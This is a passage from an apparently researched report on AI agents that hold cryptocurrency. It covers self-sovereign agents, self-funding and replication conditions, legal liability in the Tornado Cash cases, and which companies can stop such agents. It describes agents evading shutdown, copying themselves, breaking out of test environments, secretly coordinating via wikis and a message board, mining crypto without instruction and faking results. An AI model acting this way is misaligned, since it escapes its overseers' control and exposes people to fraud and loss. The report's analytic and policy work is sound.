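After 90 days, a note has an eighth of its original score. This decay suits a note about a temporary server address much better than one about an allergy, which is one reason the formula includes importance. Decay offers little protection against a false note that the agent uses the next day, and Zhang and colleagues didn't study how false memories fade over weeks. The case for removing outdated facts is stronger, because Mishra and Mishra found that agents performed better when new values replaced old ones.

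These remedies apply only to memory that the owner knows about. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported about 18,000 posts on public websites, mainly wikis, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes how the agents left answers there for one another. An audit of an agent's official memory store would not find such shared notes, and deleting the store would not remove them.

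## Could an agent keep itself running without anyone's permission?

An owner can switch an assistant off even without being able to find everything it has written down. In 2026, two groups of researchers warned that owners might not be able to switch off every future agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that earns money, rents its own servers and copies itself, so it keeps running even if its developer loses interest or disappears. Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down.

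Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but they consider one possible in the near term. Their case depends on the agent earning at least what it costs to run and making new copies faster than people remove the old ones. Agents have become much better at the skills involved, but neither group presents an agent that has met both conditions.

### Four levels of independence

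Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs to keep operating, and plans and acts without ongoing human involvement. They describe four levels leading to self-sovereignty, each of which removes one way to stop an agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks, using a sponsor's accounts, servers and money | The sponsor ends the process or cancels the passwords |
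| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn at least what it costs to run | The host shuts down the machine, however much money the agent has |
| 3. Replicating | Start copies on other machines and pass on its keys and memory | People remove copies faster than it makes them, or its way of earning money stops working |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change | No single company or administrator can do it alone |

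By this scheme, Truth Terminal and TEE_HEE were at Level 1, because people paid for their servers. Qu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as managing a cryptocurrency wallet, but Ayrey held the keys. Spore.fun's agents are harder to place because they reproduced, a Level 3 ability, but they all rented servers from one company and their developers had a killswitch. An agent can evidently gain these abilities out of order, and reproducing adds little independence while one company can stop every copy.

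Allen and colleagues make a stronger claim than Qu and colleagues, who require only that no single party could easily shut the agent down. If three companies could stop an agent by acting together, it might count as self-sovereign but not as unstoppable. Allen and colleagues also allow for more ways such an agent could arise. Someone might deploy it specifically to persist, perhaps maliciously, or an agent doing ordinary work might escape its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in, and replicate. An unstoppable agent might not need to earn money, since a rich sponsor could pay its running costs.

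### Can an agent pay its own way?

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue covers its operating cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge C_{\text{op}}$$

Here *R* is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[*R*] is its expected value. The operating cost, $C_{\text{op}}$, is everything the agent spends in that period on model calls, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. The cost of failed attempts can be large, because an agent that succeeds on one attempt in four pays for all four.

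Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. They also cite a report by the AI company MiniMax that its M2.5 model can cost about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, which comes to $168 for a week of continuous work. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would make a profit of about $32 a week, though Qu and colleagues don't make this calculation.

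The calculation would be misleading, because the revenue comes from one system and the cost from another. The blog agent earned about ten cents a post, so at $1 an hour it would have had to publish ten posts an hour to break even. Its actual costs are unknown. It may have lost money using a more expensive model, or written all its posts in an afternoon for a few dollars. The $1 figure also comes from MiniMax, which sells the model, and an agent's tools, transaction fees and failed attempts could well add to the cost.

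The $200 is also weak evidence of expected revenue. It comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder, and people whose agents earned nothing have less reason to post. Estimating E[*R*] would require averaging over all such attempts, including the failures, for much longer than a week. The blog agent earned its money through a platform that could change its rules or close the account. Qu and colleagues expect profit opportunities to shrink over time as platforms respond.

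Even a genuine profit of $32 a week might not keep an agent alive, because income varies. Suppose the agent has $500 in reserve, and its weekly profit averages $32 but typically varies by $200 in either direction. If μ is the average profit, σ the standard deviation and *B* the reserve, a standard approximation for the chance that it eventually runs out of money is

$$P(\text{ruin}) \approx e^{-2\mu B/\sigma^2} = e^{-0.8} \approx 45\%$$

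If the agent only breaks even on average, μ is zero and the formula gives 100%. An agent that exactly meets the published condition would therefore eventually go broke unless somebody rescued it. Qu and colleagues say that an agent needs reserves, but their condition doesn't include them.

They also answer the objection that self-funding is too difficult, arguing that an agent only needs to make money in a narrow field or some of the time. This is reasonable, since an idle program costs little. But somebody has to store its files while it waits, and something has to start it again.

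The best evidence on whether agents can do paid work is the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite it first to show that agents can complete such projects and later to show that they rarely do. In the October 2025 results, a leading agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects.

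That score is now too old to describe the best agents. Allen and colleagues cite research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of task leading agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that the pace is increasing. At that rate, that length would have quadrupled in the fourteen months to December 2026. Agents today would very probably score much higher than 2.5%, though task length alone can't predict the score because freelance projects can fail for other reasons.

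A higher score would not necessarily mean a profit. An agent that completed half the projects could still lose money if its model calls cost more than the clients paid, and one that completed very few could make a profit by choosing the right ones. Qu and colleagues therefore call for tests that measure revenue and cost together.

Better models also don't necessarily make independent agents more profitable. If a model can do a job well, any company can use it to offer the same service, and competition will push the price down towards the cost of running the model. An agent with no legal owner would find it harder than a company to sign contracts, borrow money and use the cheapest host, so its costs would probably be higher. Qu and colleagues worry that self-sovereign agents could come to dominate markets for simple digital work because they never stop and are cheap to copy, but agents that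 work for companies have the same advantages.

### Copying itself faster than people remove it

A self-funding agent on one machine still depends on that machine's owner. At Level 3 it starts copies elsewhere, and the group of copies can persist if

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

where the first rate is how fast new working copies appear and the second is how fast people remove them.

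A program can copy an agent in two ways. It can copy the agent's code, memory and keys to another server, where the copy can call the same company's model over the internet. This is technically easy, but the model company can stop all the copies at once by refusing their requests. The program can also copy the model itself, which requires access to its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. This kind of copy can run without a model company, but it needs much more powerful hardware.

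In research that Pan and colleagues began publishing in December 2024, models created live, separate copies of themselves on the machine they were already running on. Allen and colleagues describe this as passing a red line, because it could help a system evade shutdown. The research shows that models can do the technical work of copying themselves, but the original and the copy share a computer, so its owner can shut both down at once. The models also didn't have to find another computer or pay for it.

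RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in April 2025, covers those harder steps. As Allen and colleagues summarise it, models succeeded on many of the component tasks, such as starting cloud servers and writing programs that spread by themselves. They couldn't complete the whole process, and had particular trouble with identity checks.

An agent that does well on each step of a process can still fail to complete it. If a process has ten steps and an agent succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes all ten only about 35% of the time, unless it can retry the steps that fail. If it can never pass one of the steps, it cannot complete the process, however well it does the other nine.

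Identity checks were the hardest step for the models, and unlike the other steps, they can't be solved by intelligence alone. A cloud company may ask for a phone number, a payment card or an official document, and an agent has none of its own. It would have to deceive the company, get help from a person, or find a host that doesn't check. Companies can deliberately make these checks harder to pass, and Qu and colleagues recommend them as one way to keep automated agents out of sensitive services.

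In controlled tests reported by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, models had become more successful at obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% in late 2023.

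Allen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that replication onto outside computers "remains out of reach", but their evidence was the RepliBench results from sixteen months earlier. Current models are probably much closer to managing it. However, AISI describes its replication tasks as simplified, and a model that passes a simulated identity check might not get past a real company's fraud department.

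The replication condition also makes survival look easier than it would be. If copies appear and disappear independently, and each copy produces new ones twice as fast as people remove it, a family that starts with a single copy still has a 50% chance of dying out, mostly because people may remove the first copy before it reproduces. In practice, removals would not be independent, so an agent could lose all its copies within an hour even after months of replicating. A model company can cut off every copy that uses its service, and a host that has identified one copy can search for the same program on its other machines.

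Each copy also has to earn enough to cover its own running costs. If ten copies write the same kind of blog post, they compete for the same readers and may not earn ten times as much as one. Spore.fun's agents had a similar problem when buyers lost interest in their tokens, and reproduction stopped after five generations.

### Would anyone build one?

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that developers have little reason to create agents they can't control. They reply that most of the dangers to a profitable agent come from platforms, which can suspend its accounts or change their rules. An agent that depends less on any platform should earn more in the long run, so independence would be in the developer's interest.

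This reply mixes up two kinds of independence. A developer who wants an agent to survive a suspended account may have no wish to lose control of it personally, and would probably keep a way to collect the profits. Qu and colleagues' own discussion of wallets supports this. They describe three arrangements for an agent that has copied itself:

- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns.
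- All the copies share a wallet with the developer, who can hinder them by withdrawing the money.
- Each copy has a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into one it shares with the developer, like a tax.

Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. The shared wallet lets someone intervene. Payments to a developer's wallet also leave a trail that could help investigators find the person who benefits.

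Qu and colleagues' other reply, that some people release software for reasons other than profit, is more convincing. They mention Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the free-software project GNU as systems that began as experiments. The makers of TEE_HEE locked themselves out of their own bot for a week to prove a point. One developer who wants to do this permanently would be enough, and an anonymous developer may not worry much about legal liability.

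But the Web and GNU also lasted because many people wanted to use and maintain them, and Bitcoin runs because thousands of people choose to run it. Qu and colleagues also cite botnets, networks of hijacked computers, as systems that had large effects despite being rare at first. Botnets run without the permission of the computers' owners, but criminals maintain them, so none of these systems survived without people who wanted it to.

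### Why many goals favour money and survival

An agent might try to stay running even if nobody designed it to. Allen and colleagues point to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would adopt some of the same intermediate ones. Whatever its goal, an agent can usually achieve more with extra money and computing power, and it can do nothing once someone switches it off. An agent that plans well enough would therefore tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if it valued neither for its own sake.

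*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) applies this argument to money. Cryptocurrency would be useful for almost any goal because people can exchange it for so many goods and services. The paper also describes a simpler failure, in which the developer sets a goal carelessly and the agent finds a harmful shortcut. For example, an agent that is supposed to get as many reposts as possible on X might learn that abusive posts work best. Marino and Juels expect cryptocurrency to offer many such shortcuts, since an agent with money can buy services and hire helpers.

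The argument is strongest for an agent that plans far ahead and has a goal with no natural end, such as increasing the value of a portfolio. An assistant booking one flight gains little from a large bank balance, and trying to get one would take time and might alert its owner. Developers also train models to follow instructions and behave acceptably, so a model may not pursue any single goal as relentlessly as the argument assumes. But people increasingly give agents long, open-ended jobs, and nobody can yet guarantee that training has had the intended effect.

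At least one incident is suggestive. Marino and Juels report that researchers at Alibaba were surprised to find that an agent they were developing had, without being told to, opened hidden network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency (earn coins by doing computing work for a blockchain). Instrumental convergence would predict this behaviour, but a single incident can't establish its cause. The agent may have sought money as a means to some other goal, or it may have stumbled on the behaviour while trying things out in training.

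Qu and colleagues assume that the developer gives the agent a goal such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and that the agent keeps it. The debate over whether agents have a hidden drive to survive hardly matters for agents like these. Conway Research's Automaton, which stops existing if it can't pay, comes close to this design.

Qu and colleagues fear that an agent might discover that spam, phishing or other fraud pays better than honest work. Unlike ordinary malicious software, which does what its author wrote, such an agent could improve its methods by observing what worked. It could also hire people, possibly for illegal jobs, through existing websites where agents pay people to do physical tasks. Training a model to respect the law should make this less likely, but Qu and colleagues don't expect it to be a complete safeguard when crime is profitable.

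### What cryptocurrency adds

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents cryptocurrency creates new kinds of harm that would not arise with ordinary money. In their main example, someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent creates a pyramid scheme that runs as a smart contract on a blockchain. They distinguish three problems that could follow:

- **Autonomy.** No bank can block or reverse the payments, and there may be no way to delete the contract. It can go on taking people's money even after someone has switched off the agent.
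- **Anonymity.** The contract comes from an address with no name attached. Investigators may be unable to tell which agent created it, or whether an agent was involved at all.
- **Automaticity.** A smart contract can pay out automatically when a condition is met. If the agent used its profits to offer a reward for a crime, an accomplice wouldn't need to trust the agent or even know that it was one.

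The evidence for the second problem is already fairly good. Analysts studying public records of x402 payments could not agree on how many of the payers were agents, even though the payers didn't have much reason to hide. An OpenClaw agent named Lobstar Wilde also made an irreversible mistake when it meant to send someone a tip worth $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. Marino and Juels' third example, the theft from AIXBT, is less useful because the thief apparently got in through a control panel belonging to the agent's human team.

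Marino and Juels acknowledge the objection that cryptocurrency already enables these harms, whether or not an AI agent is involved. They answer that agents work at a much larger scale, make mistakes, may have the wrong goals, and can develop dangerous abilities. This answer is only partly convincing, because people have been creating fraudulent smart contracts for years, and those contracts are just as hard to delete. The biggest difference would come if no person ran the agent. Police usually stop a fraud by finding the organiser, and the threat of prison discourages some people from trying, but neither would work on a program that runs by itself.

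Marino and Juels concede that blockchains are easier to control than their reputation suggests, because exchanges, wallet companies and stablecoin issuers can all intervene. Some contracts have a built-in way to stop them, and Ethereum has rolled back transactions at least once. But they warn that criminals already get around some of these controls by using exchanges that enforce them poorly, so the controls make harm more difficult but don't prevent it.

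Many of their proposed defences use such control points. They suggest spending limits, wallets that need a person's signature as well as the agent's, off-switches in contracts that agents create, and proof of human approval before an unusual stablecoin payment. They also want developers to test every agent before release to see whether it can learn to use cryptocurrency by itself. This makes sense even for an agent that is not supposed to have money, because any computer can create an address, so a developer can't rely on not providing a wallet.

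### Breaking out and getting away

News reports in 2026 described AI agents as having escaped, but this does not necessarily mean that self-sovereign agents already exist. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four kinds of activity that people often confuse. Agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of the environments where developers meant to keep them. Full escape and insider infiltration are still hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be near.

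Sourbut's main example is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026) investigated the incident, mainly covering 7 to 13 July, and found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days, using a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments.

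Some agents also took unapproved actions on the public internet during a cybersecurity challenge set by AISI, according to Scientific American. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Not all of these were break-outs, because the count also includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

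These incidents are serious, but breaking out is much easier for an agent than running independently. The agents reach systems they are not supposed to reach, but the organisation running them still supplies the model, the computers and the electricity. To get away completely, an agent would have to keep working after its developer had switched off everything under the developer's control. It would need either a copy of a model or another company willing to answer its requests. The most capable models are the hardest to copy because their developers keep the weights secret.

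The incidents make the break-even condition less reassuring, because it applies only to an agent that pays for what it uses. An agent that could break into computers and run on them would not have to pay rent or pass an identity check, so it might not need any customers. But it would lose copies faster, because the owners of those computers would want to remove it as soon as they found it, whereas a host that receives its rent on time has no such motive.

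### Who can still refuse

An agent that covers its own costs needs several kinds of people to cooperate, even if none of them has to approve its existence. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could spread itself over several companies and countries, so central control would affect how common such agents are but not whether they exist. This is true as far as it goes, but imperfect controls can still be useful, because every refusal either raises an agent's costs or reduces its income. Even if the $200 in income and the $168 in costs did belong to the same agent, a 20% rise in costs would turn its profit into a loss.

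Hosts can end an agent's rental, and an agent that avoids hosts with identity checks has fewer to choose from. A host may also be able to copy the agent's wallet key, even from an enclave. An agent that moves to obscure hosts to avoid supervision therefore trusts its money to people it knows very little about.

**Model companies** can refuse requests. An agent can avoid depending on them by running a freely available model, but it then needs a more expensive server, and the model may be less capable than those its competitors use. Some services that pass requests to models accept cryptocurrency, which makes it easier for an agent to pay, but they can still close an account that breaks their rules.

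**Exchanges and stablecoin issuers** matter less than they once did, because an agent can now pay some hosts and model services without converting its money into national currency. Qu and colleagues write that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet under the blockchain's own rules. But an issuer can still freeze any of its stablecoins that the wallet holds, and a more volatile currency may lose value just before the agent's hosting bill is due.

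**Customers** may be the hardest thing for an agent to replace. It can run the same program on a second host, but copying the program doesn't create demand for what it sells. Most sellers on x402 have earned a few dollars at most. Buyers may also prefer a supplier they can complain to or sue, which puts an agent that nobody owns at a disadvantage. Such an agent would fail if its customers bought elsewhere, even without an organised boycott.

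An agent with several possible hosts, a freely available model and a steady income could keep running if any one party it relied on refused to deal with it. Stopping it would require several of them to notice it and act together. Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone could reliably detect and shut down such an agent on decentralised infrastructure, where no single party has the authority to stop it. Qu and colleagues suggest that companies watch for unusual patterns in automated server rentals. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do. Detection would be especially hard if the agent were well behaved, because a host has little reason to investigate a small customer who pays on time.

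## Who answers for an agent that holds its own money

A host may have no reason to investigate a customer who pays on time, but anyone the customer harms would. If an agent takes payment for work it never delivers, the people who paid need someone to sue, or at least a company that can freeze the money. Banks prepare for this by checking and recording who owns each account, but nobody keeps such a record for self-custody wallets.

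The main US rules on moving money apply to businesses that transfer or exchange it for other people. An agent that buys things from its own wallet usually does neither, so the rules impose very few requirements on the agent or the person who runs it.

### Buying things and moving money

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, administers the country's main law against money laundering, the Bank Secrecy Act. A money transmitter has to register with FinCEN, keep records and report suspicious transactions. In its guidance on virtual currency, FinCEN (2013) sorted the people who handle it into three groups:

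- **Users** obtain virtual currency to buy goods or services.
- **Exchangers** are in the business of exchanging it for ordinary money, other funds or other virtual currency.
- **Administrators** are in the business of issuing a virtual currency and have the authority to withdraw it from circulation.

Users have no duties under these rules. Exchangers and administrators count as money transmitters if they accept and transmit virtual currency, or buy or sell it, unless an exemption applies. Transmission means accepting value from one person and sending it to another person or place "by any means".

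Allen and colleagues present this division as a sign that US regulation has gradually adapted to a movement that wanted to avoid intermediaries. The division is also practical because exchanges are few and have offices and bank accounts, whereas millions of people hold cryptocurrency. Most of those people eventually need ordinary money for rent or taxes, and an exchange can identify them when they convert their cryptocurrency. This works less well for an agent that can pay all its bills in cryptocurrency.

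Under further guidance that FinCEN issued in May 2019, a company that holds cryptocurrency for customers is a money transmitter, but a person who uses a self-custody wallet to buy things on their own behalf is not. To classify a wallet company, FinCEN looks at who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment network, and whether the company has total independent control over the money. Running a service that hides where money came from counts as money transmission, but supplying software that does so does not.

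Other authorities focus on intermediaries too. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, said in 2021 that people with control or sufficient influence over a supposedly decentralised service may have the duties of a financial company. Under EU rules, a cryptocurrency company must check whether its customer controls a self-custody wallet before moving more than €1,000 between that wallet and the customer's account. A direct payment between two self-custody wallets doesn't trigger this check.

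### Applying the rules to an agent

Suppose an agent earns stablecoins by writing market reports and spends them on data and server time. It buys for its operator's business, so the operator is a user and doesn't need to register. If clients start sending the agent money to pass on to their freelancers, it is accepting value from one person and sending it to another, and the operator probably needs to register. If the agent instead hires a freelancer to help with its own reports, the payment is part of the service it sells. Such payments are exempt unless the business's only service is moving money.

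The rules on trading are less clear. FinCEN ruled in 2014 that a company investing only for its own account was not a money transmitter. This narrowed its 2013 guidance, which covers exchangers who buy or sell virtual currency "for any reason" and might otherwise seem to include an agent that trades its operator's savings. Spore.fun's agents are harder to classify because they sold tokens they had created. The 2013 guidance treats someone who creates units of a decentralised currency and sells them for money or its equivalent as a transmitter, but FinCEN was thinking of mining rather than memecoins when it wrote that.

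A company that holds an agent's key and can use it freely looks like a custodian. But some wallets keep the key in an enclave that signs only when the agent requests it and the spending policy allows it. It is debatable whether a company that runs such an enclave has "total independent control", particularly if it can change the enclave's software.

All these duties apply to a "person", which the regulations define as an individual, an organisation or another entity with legal personality. A language model is none of these. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) likewise treats the agent as doing the work, while the human or institution it acts for remains the legal principal. Gong adds that one task may also involve a model company, a data supplier, a wallet operator and other agents, so someone has to establish whether every important step stayed within the principal's instructions. This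 could be difficult after a wrong payment.

In ordinary finance, somebody has to settle who bears any losses before an agent can trade, which avoids part of the problem. Blockchain markets require no such agreement. Gong expects agents to try finance there first for that reason, not because those markets are safer.

If an agent had no operator, nobody would be the user. That would matter little while the agent only bought things, because users have no duties. If it began moving other people's money, FinCEN's 2019 guidance would offer a partial answer. It says that when a decentralised application transmits money, the definition of a money transmitter can apply to the application, its owners or operators, or both. In practice, investigators would look for the people behind it. The guidance also says that creating such an application does not in itself make its developer a money transmitter,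 but that using or deploying it to transmit money can.

### Roman Storm and software that runs by itself

The Tornado Cash prosecutions tested how far people are responsible for financial software they cannot fully control. Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev created Tornado Cash in 2019. Users deposited cryptocurrency in a common pool and later withdrew it to a different address, which made the payment hard to trace. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the founders never took custody of the money because the pools ran on smart contracts that nobody could alter. Holders of a Tornado Cash token voted on decisions about the platform, and the founders could profit from the tokens they owned.

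In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, alleging that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. A federal appeals court ruled in late 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unalterable contracts, because software that nobody can own or control is not property that the Treasury can block under the sanctions law. The ruling did not protect the founders Storm and Semenov from the criminal charges US prosecutors had brought against them in 2023, and Semenov remains wanted.

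Storm argued before trial that he could not be a money transmitter without controlling the funds. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected this argument in 2024. According to Protos' *Judge rules crypto protocols can be money transmitters without control*, she said control was only one of four tests, apparently the considerations in the 2019 guidance. Coin Center, which advocates for cryptocurrency users and had supported Storm's motion, complained that she gave her reasons in a conference call and did not intend to publish a full written opinion. The ruling is therefore hard for other developers to rely on.

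Before the trial, prosecutors narrowed the money-transmission charge against Storm. According to the law firm Venable (2025), they did so after a Justice Department memo discouraged "regulation by prosecution", and then focused on the claim that he had helped transmit funds he knew came from crime. This version of the offence applies whether or not the defendant had a licence.

On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* emphasises that, after writing the code, the founders paid for infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million, and that Storm carried on after learning that criminals were using it. The defence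 replied that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to assist one, according to *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) by the DeFi Education Fund, which campaigns for developers like Storm.

The verdict may still be overturned. Storm asked Judge Failla in September 2025 to acquit him, and she has said that the verdict's stability is "very much in play". The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that she heard arguments in April 2026 but had not ruled by late August, when she moved the retrial on the other two charges to 26 April 2027. Storm has not been sentenced on the conviction, which carries up to five years in prison, and the two remaining charges carry up to 40.

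Storm's lawyers have also cited a Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers pirating music over its service. The comparison is partly persuasive, but Cox was a civil copyright case, and a jury convicted Storm under a criminal law about knowingly moving the proceeds of crime.

If Failla's reading stands, it could affect companies that never hold an agent's money. Facilitators for x402 payments, which submit transfers that an agent has already signed, resemble the relayers that helped Tornado Cash users make withdrawals for a fee. Storm has complained that Chainalysis, which helped the government trace funds for his case, ran a relayer in 2022. A facilitator that processes ordinary purchases seems a much less likely target than a relayer for a mixing service, but never having controlled the money may not be a complete defence for either.

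### Alexey Pertsev and the missing off-switch

A Dutch court had gone further in May 2024, when it convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, the court's summary, describes $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency from 36 thefts, or $2.2 billion by a broader count.

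Pertsev said that users were responsible for any abuse and that the technology made it impossible for him to prevent it. The court answered that Tornado Cash worked the way its makers had designed it. If he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, it said, "he should have built it in". The court also relied on his conduct after launch, when he joined chats about stolen cryptocurrency entering Tornado Cash and kept improving the software until his arrest in August 2022.

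Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, objects that the court treated the code as the criminal and then held a developer responsible for it. In the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), she asks whether someone who publishes unchangeable software must answer forever for what strangers do with it. Bijzonderstrafrecht.nl's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak* presents a narrower Dutch legal critique, which argues that Pertsev's guilt should depend on what he knew about particular criminal funds when he took particular actions, and that the judgment does not adequately address this.

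Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. In 2026 the appeal court had not announced a hearing date, and the moderator of de Boer's panel hoped for one in 2027.

The court's reasoning would be awkward for a developer who deliberately makes an agent impossible to stop. TEE_HEE's makers locked themselves out of its accounts for a week, but they included a timed way back in. A developer who left out any way back in could hardly use the lack of control as an excuse if a court regarded it as a design choice.

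Even so, there are good reasons not to treat these cases as rules for agents. Tornado Cash moved money for strangers, while most agents buy things for their operators. Both defendants maintained and profited from a service they knew criminals were using, which is quite different from publishing an agent and later learning it had committed fraud. In August 2025 the Justice Department also said it would not approve new charges like the one against Storm over truly decentralised software whose makers lack custody and control of users' assets. A later administration could reverse that policy, and it doesn't bind Dutch courts.

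De Boer's best argument also fits agents less well. She calls software neutral because the user decides whether to do good or harm with it. An agent that chooses its own way to make money may have no user who made that decision. This could count against the developer, who set the goal and released the program, or in the developer's favour, if nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Neither trial had to settle this.

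Finding the responsible person is sometimes the main difficulty. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixing service Bitcoin Fog. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. Investigators might similarly trace an anonymous agent to whoever first funded its wallet, but that person may not have written or deployed the agent.

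### Who can step in, and what they can reach

A prosecution takes years, which is too slow to stop an agent that can spend its money in seconds. Several companies can act sooner, but each controls only part of what the agent has.

| Who | What it can do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze its own tokens at any address | Bitcoin, ether and other issuers' tokens |
| Exchange | Refuse to convert money, or hold what the agent has deposited there | Payments between self-custody wallets |
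| Host | End the program on its machines | The wallet's balance and copies on other hosts |
| Model company | Close the account the agent uses | An agent running a freely available model |
| Website | Block the agent's visits and purchases | Its business with other sites |

Stablecoin issuers matter most for agents, since nearly all x402 payments use USDC. The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, turns their ability to freeze tokens into a legal requirement. An issuer must have the technical means to seize, freeze or destroy its stablecoins, or prevent their transfer, and must do so when lawfully ordered. The act also makes issuers financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act and requires them to back every token with cash or similarly safe assets. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. From July 2028, exchanges and similar companies generally may not offer Americans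 stablecoins from issuers not permitted under the act, unless the issuer is foreign and meets certain conditions, including being able to obey the same kinds of orders.

An order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to appeal. It can presumably name an address whose owner is unknown, so it could cover money held by an agent that nobody admits to running. But the right to appeal is of little use if claiming the money means admitting to being behind the agent.

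Issuers check the identity of customers who buy tokens from them or redeem tokens with them, but they do not have to identify everyone else who holds the tokens. An agent that receives USDC from a buyer has no account with Circle, so Circle might first hear of the agent when a victim or the police reported its address. By then the agent could have swapped the tokens for ether.

If a host cuts the power to an enclave that holds the only copy of a key before the victims' money is recovered, the money is stuck, and no court can order anyone to sign for it. Stablecoins are safer than bitcoin in this respect, because an issuer that can destroy the tokens and create replacements could still repay the victims. However, an issuer with that power could also take money from an innocent owner by mistake.

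Websites have fewer powers, but they can use them without a court. In *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, Daodu (2026) describes how Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, two weeks after its launch on 8 September 2026. Users saw a warning that an unauthorised AI agent violated Amazon's terms of use. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it about the integration and that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. Meta replied that Muse has no access to passwords or payment methods and that the user approves every transaction.

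Both companies could be right, because Amazon cannot see an approval given inside Muse. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant and sells ads shown to people who browse its site, so it has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. JPMorgan Chase has banned outside agents from its customers' accounts, citing identity and liability. Its case seems stronger, since a bank may have to refund a transfer the customer never authorised.

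### Registering the agent or naming a person

A website could use a registry to identify the agent it was dealing with. Under ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent identities, each agent gets a unique token that points to a file with its name, services and contact addresses. Two other registries hold customer feedback and the results of checks on the agent's work. A buyer can then see whether an agent is the same one that did a good job last month.

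The standard does not require anyone's legal name, so someone who has lost money might find only a wallet address. Whoever holds the token controls the listing and can sell it along with its reputation. A fraudster with a bad record can register again.

A credential that links the agent to a person would help the victim more. Proof, an identity company in Boston, has proposed a protocol called x401. According to Daodu, it lets a website require the person behind an agent to verify their identity with a government ID and a biometric signature before a transaction goes ahead. Amazon would then know whom to contact, but the protocol would not prevent every fraud. A criminal could pay somebody else to verify, and an honest person's agent could carry a valid credential and still follow an instruction planted in an email. The site also needs evidence that the person approved the purchase, or at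 least set limits that allow it.

The main objection is that such checks would end anonymous use of much of the web. A person can now read a page or compare prices without showing identification. If every agent had to present a verified identity, websites could link the agent's visits to its owner, and the identity company might learn where the agent went. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document. At the panel on Pertsev's case, Bota Jardemalie, a human rights lawyer granted political asylum after Kazakhstan pursued her, called privacy technology a form of protection. She warned that authoritarian governments use Western financial standards against their critics. She was discussing private payments, but a dissident who uses an agent to pay for a website would face the same danger.

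Credentials could also replace one gatekeeper with another. If large shops accept them from only two or three companies, those companies can decide which agents may do business, much as a bank decides who gets an account. Allen and colleagues list avoiding finance's usual human-ownership model as one possible attraction of cryptocurrency for agents, and a compulsory ID check would remove much of that appeal.

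A website could reduce these drawbacks by asking for less information. In a three-cent data purchase, the seller has already been paid and has little reason to check a passport. For a loan or a large refundable order, it has more reason to want someone it can pursue. Even then, the credential could confirm only that an identity company knows who the responsible person is, and the company would keep the name private unless a court ordered disclosure. People would still have to trust the identity company, and the arrangement would not protect a dissident from a government that can get such an order.

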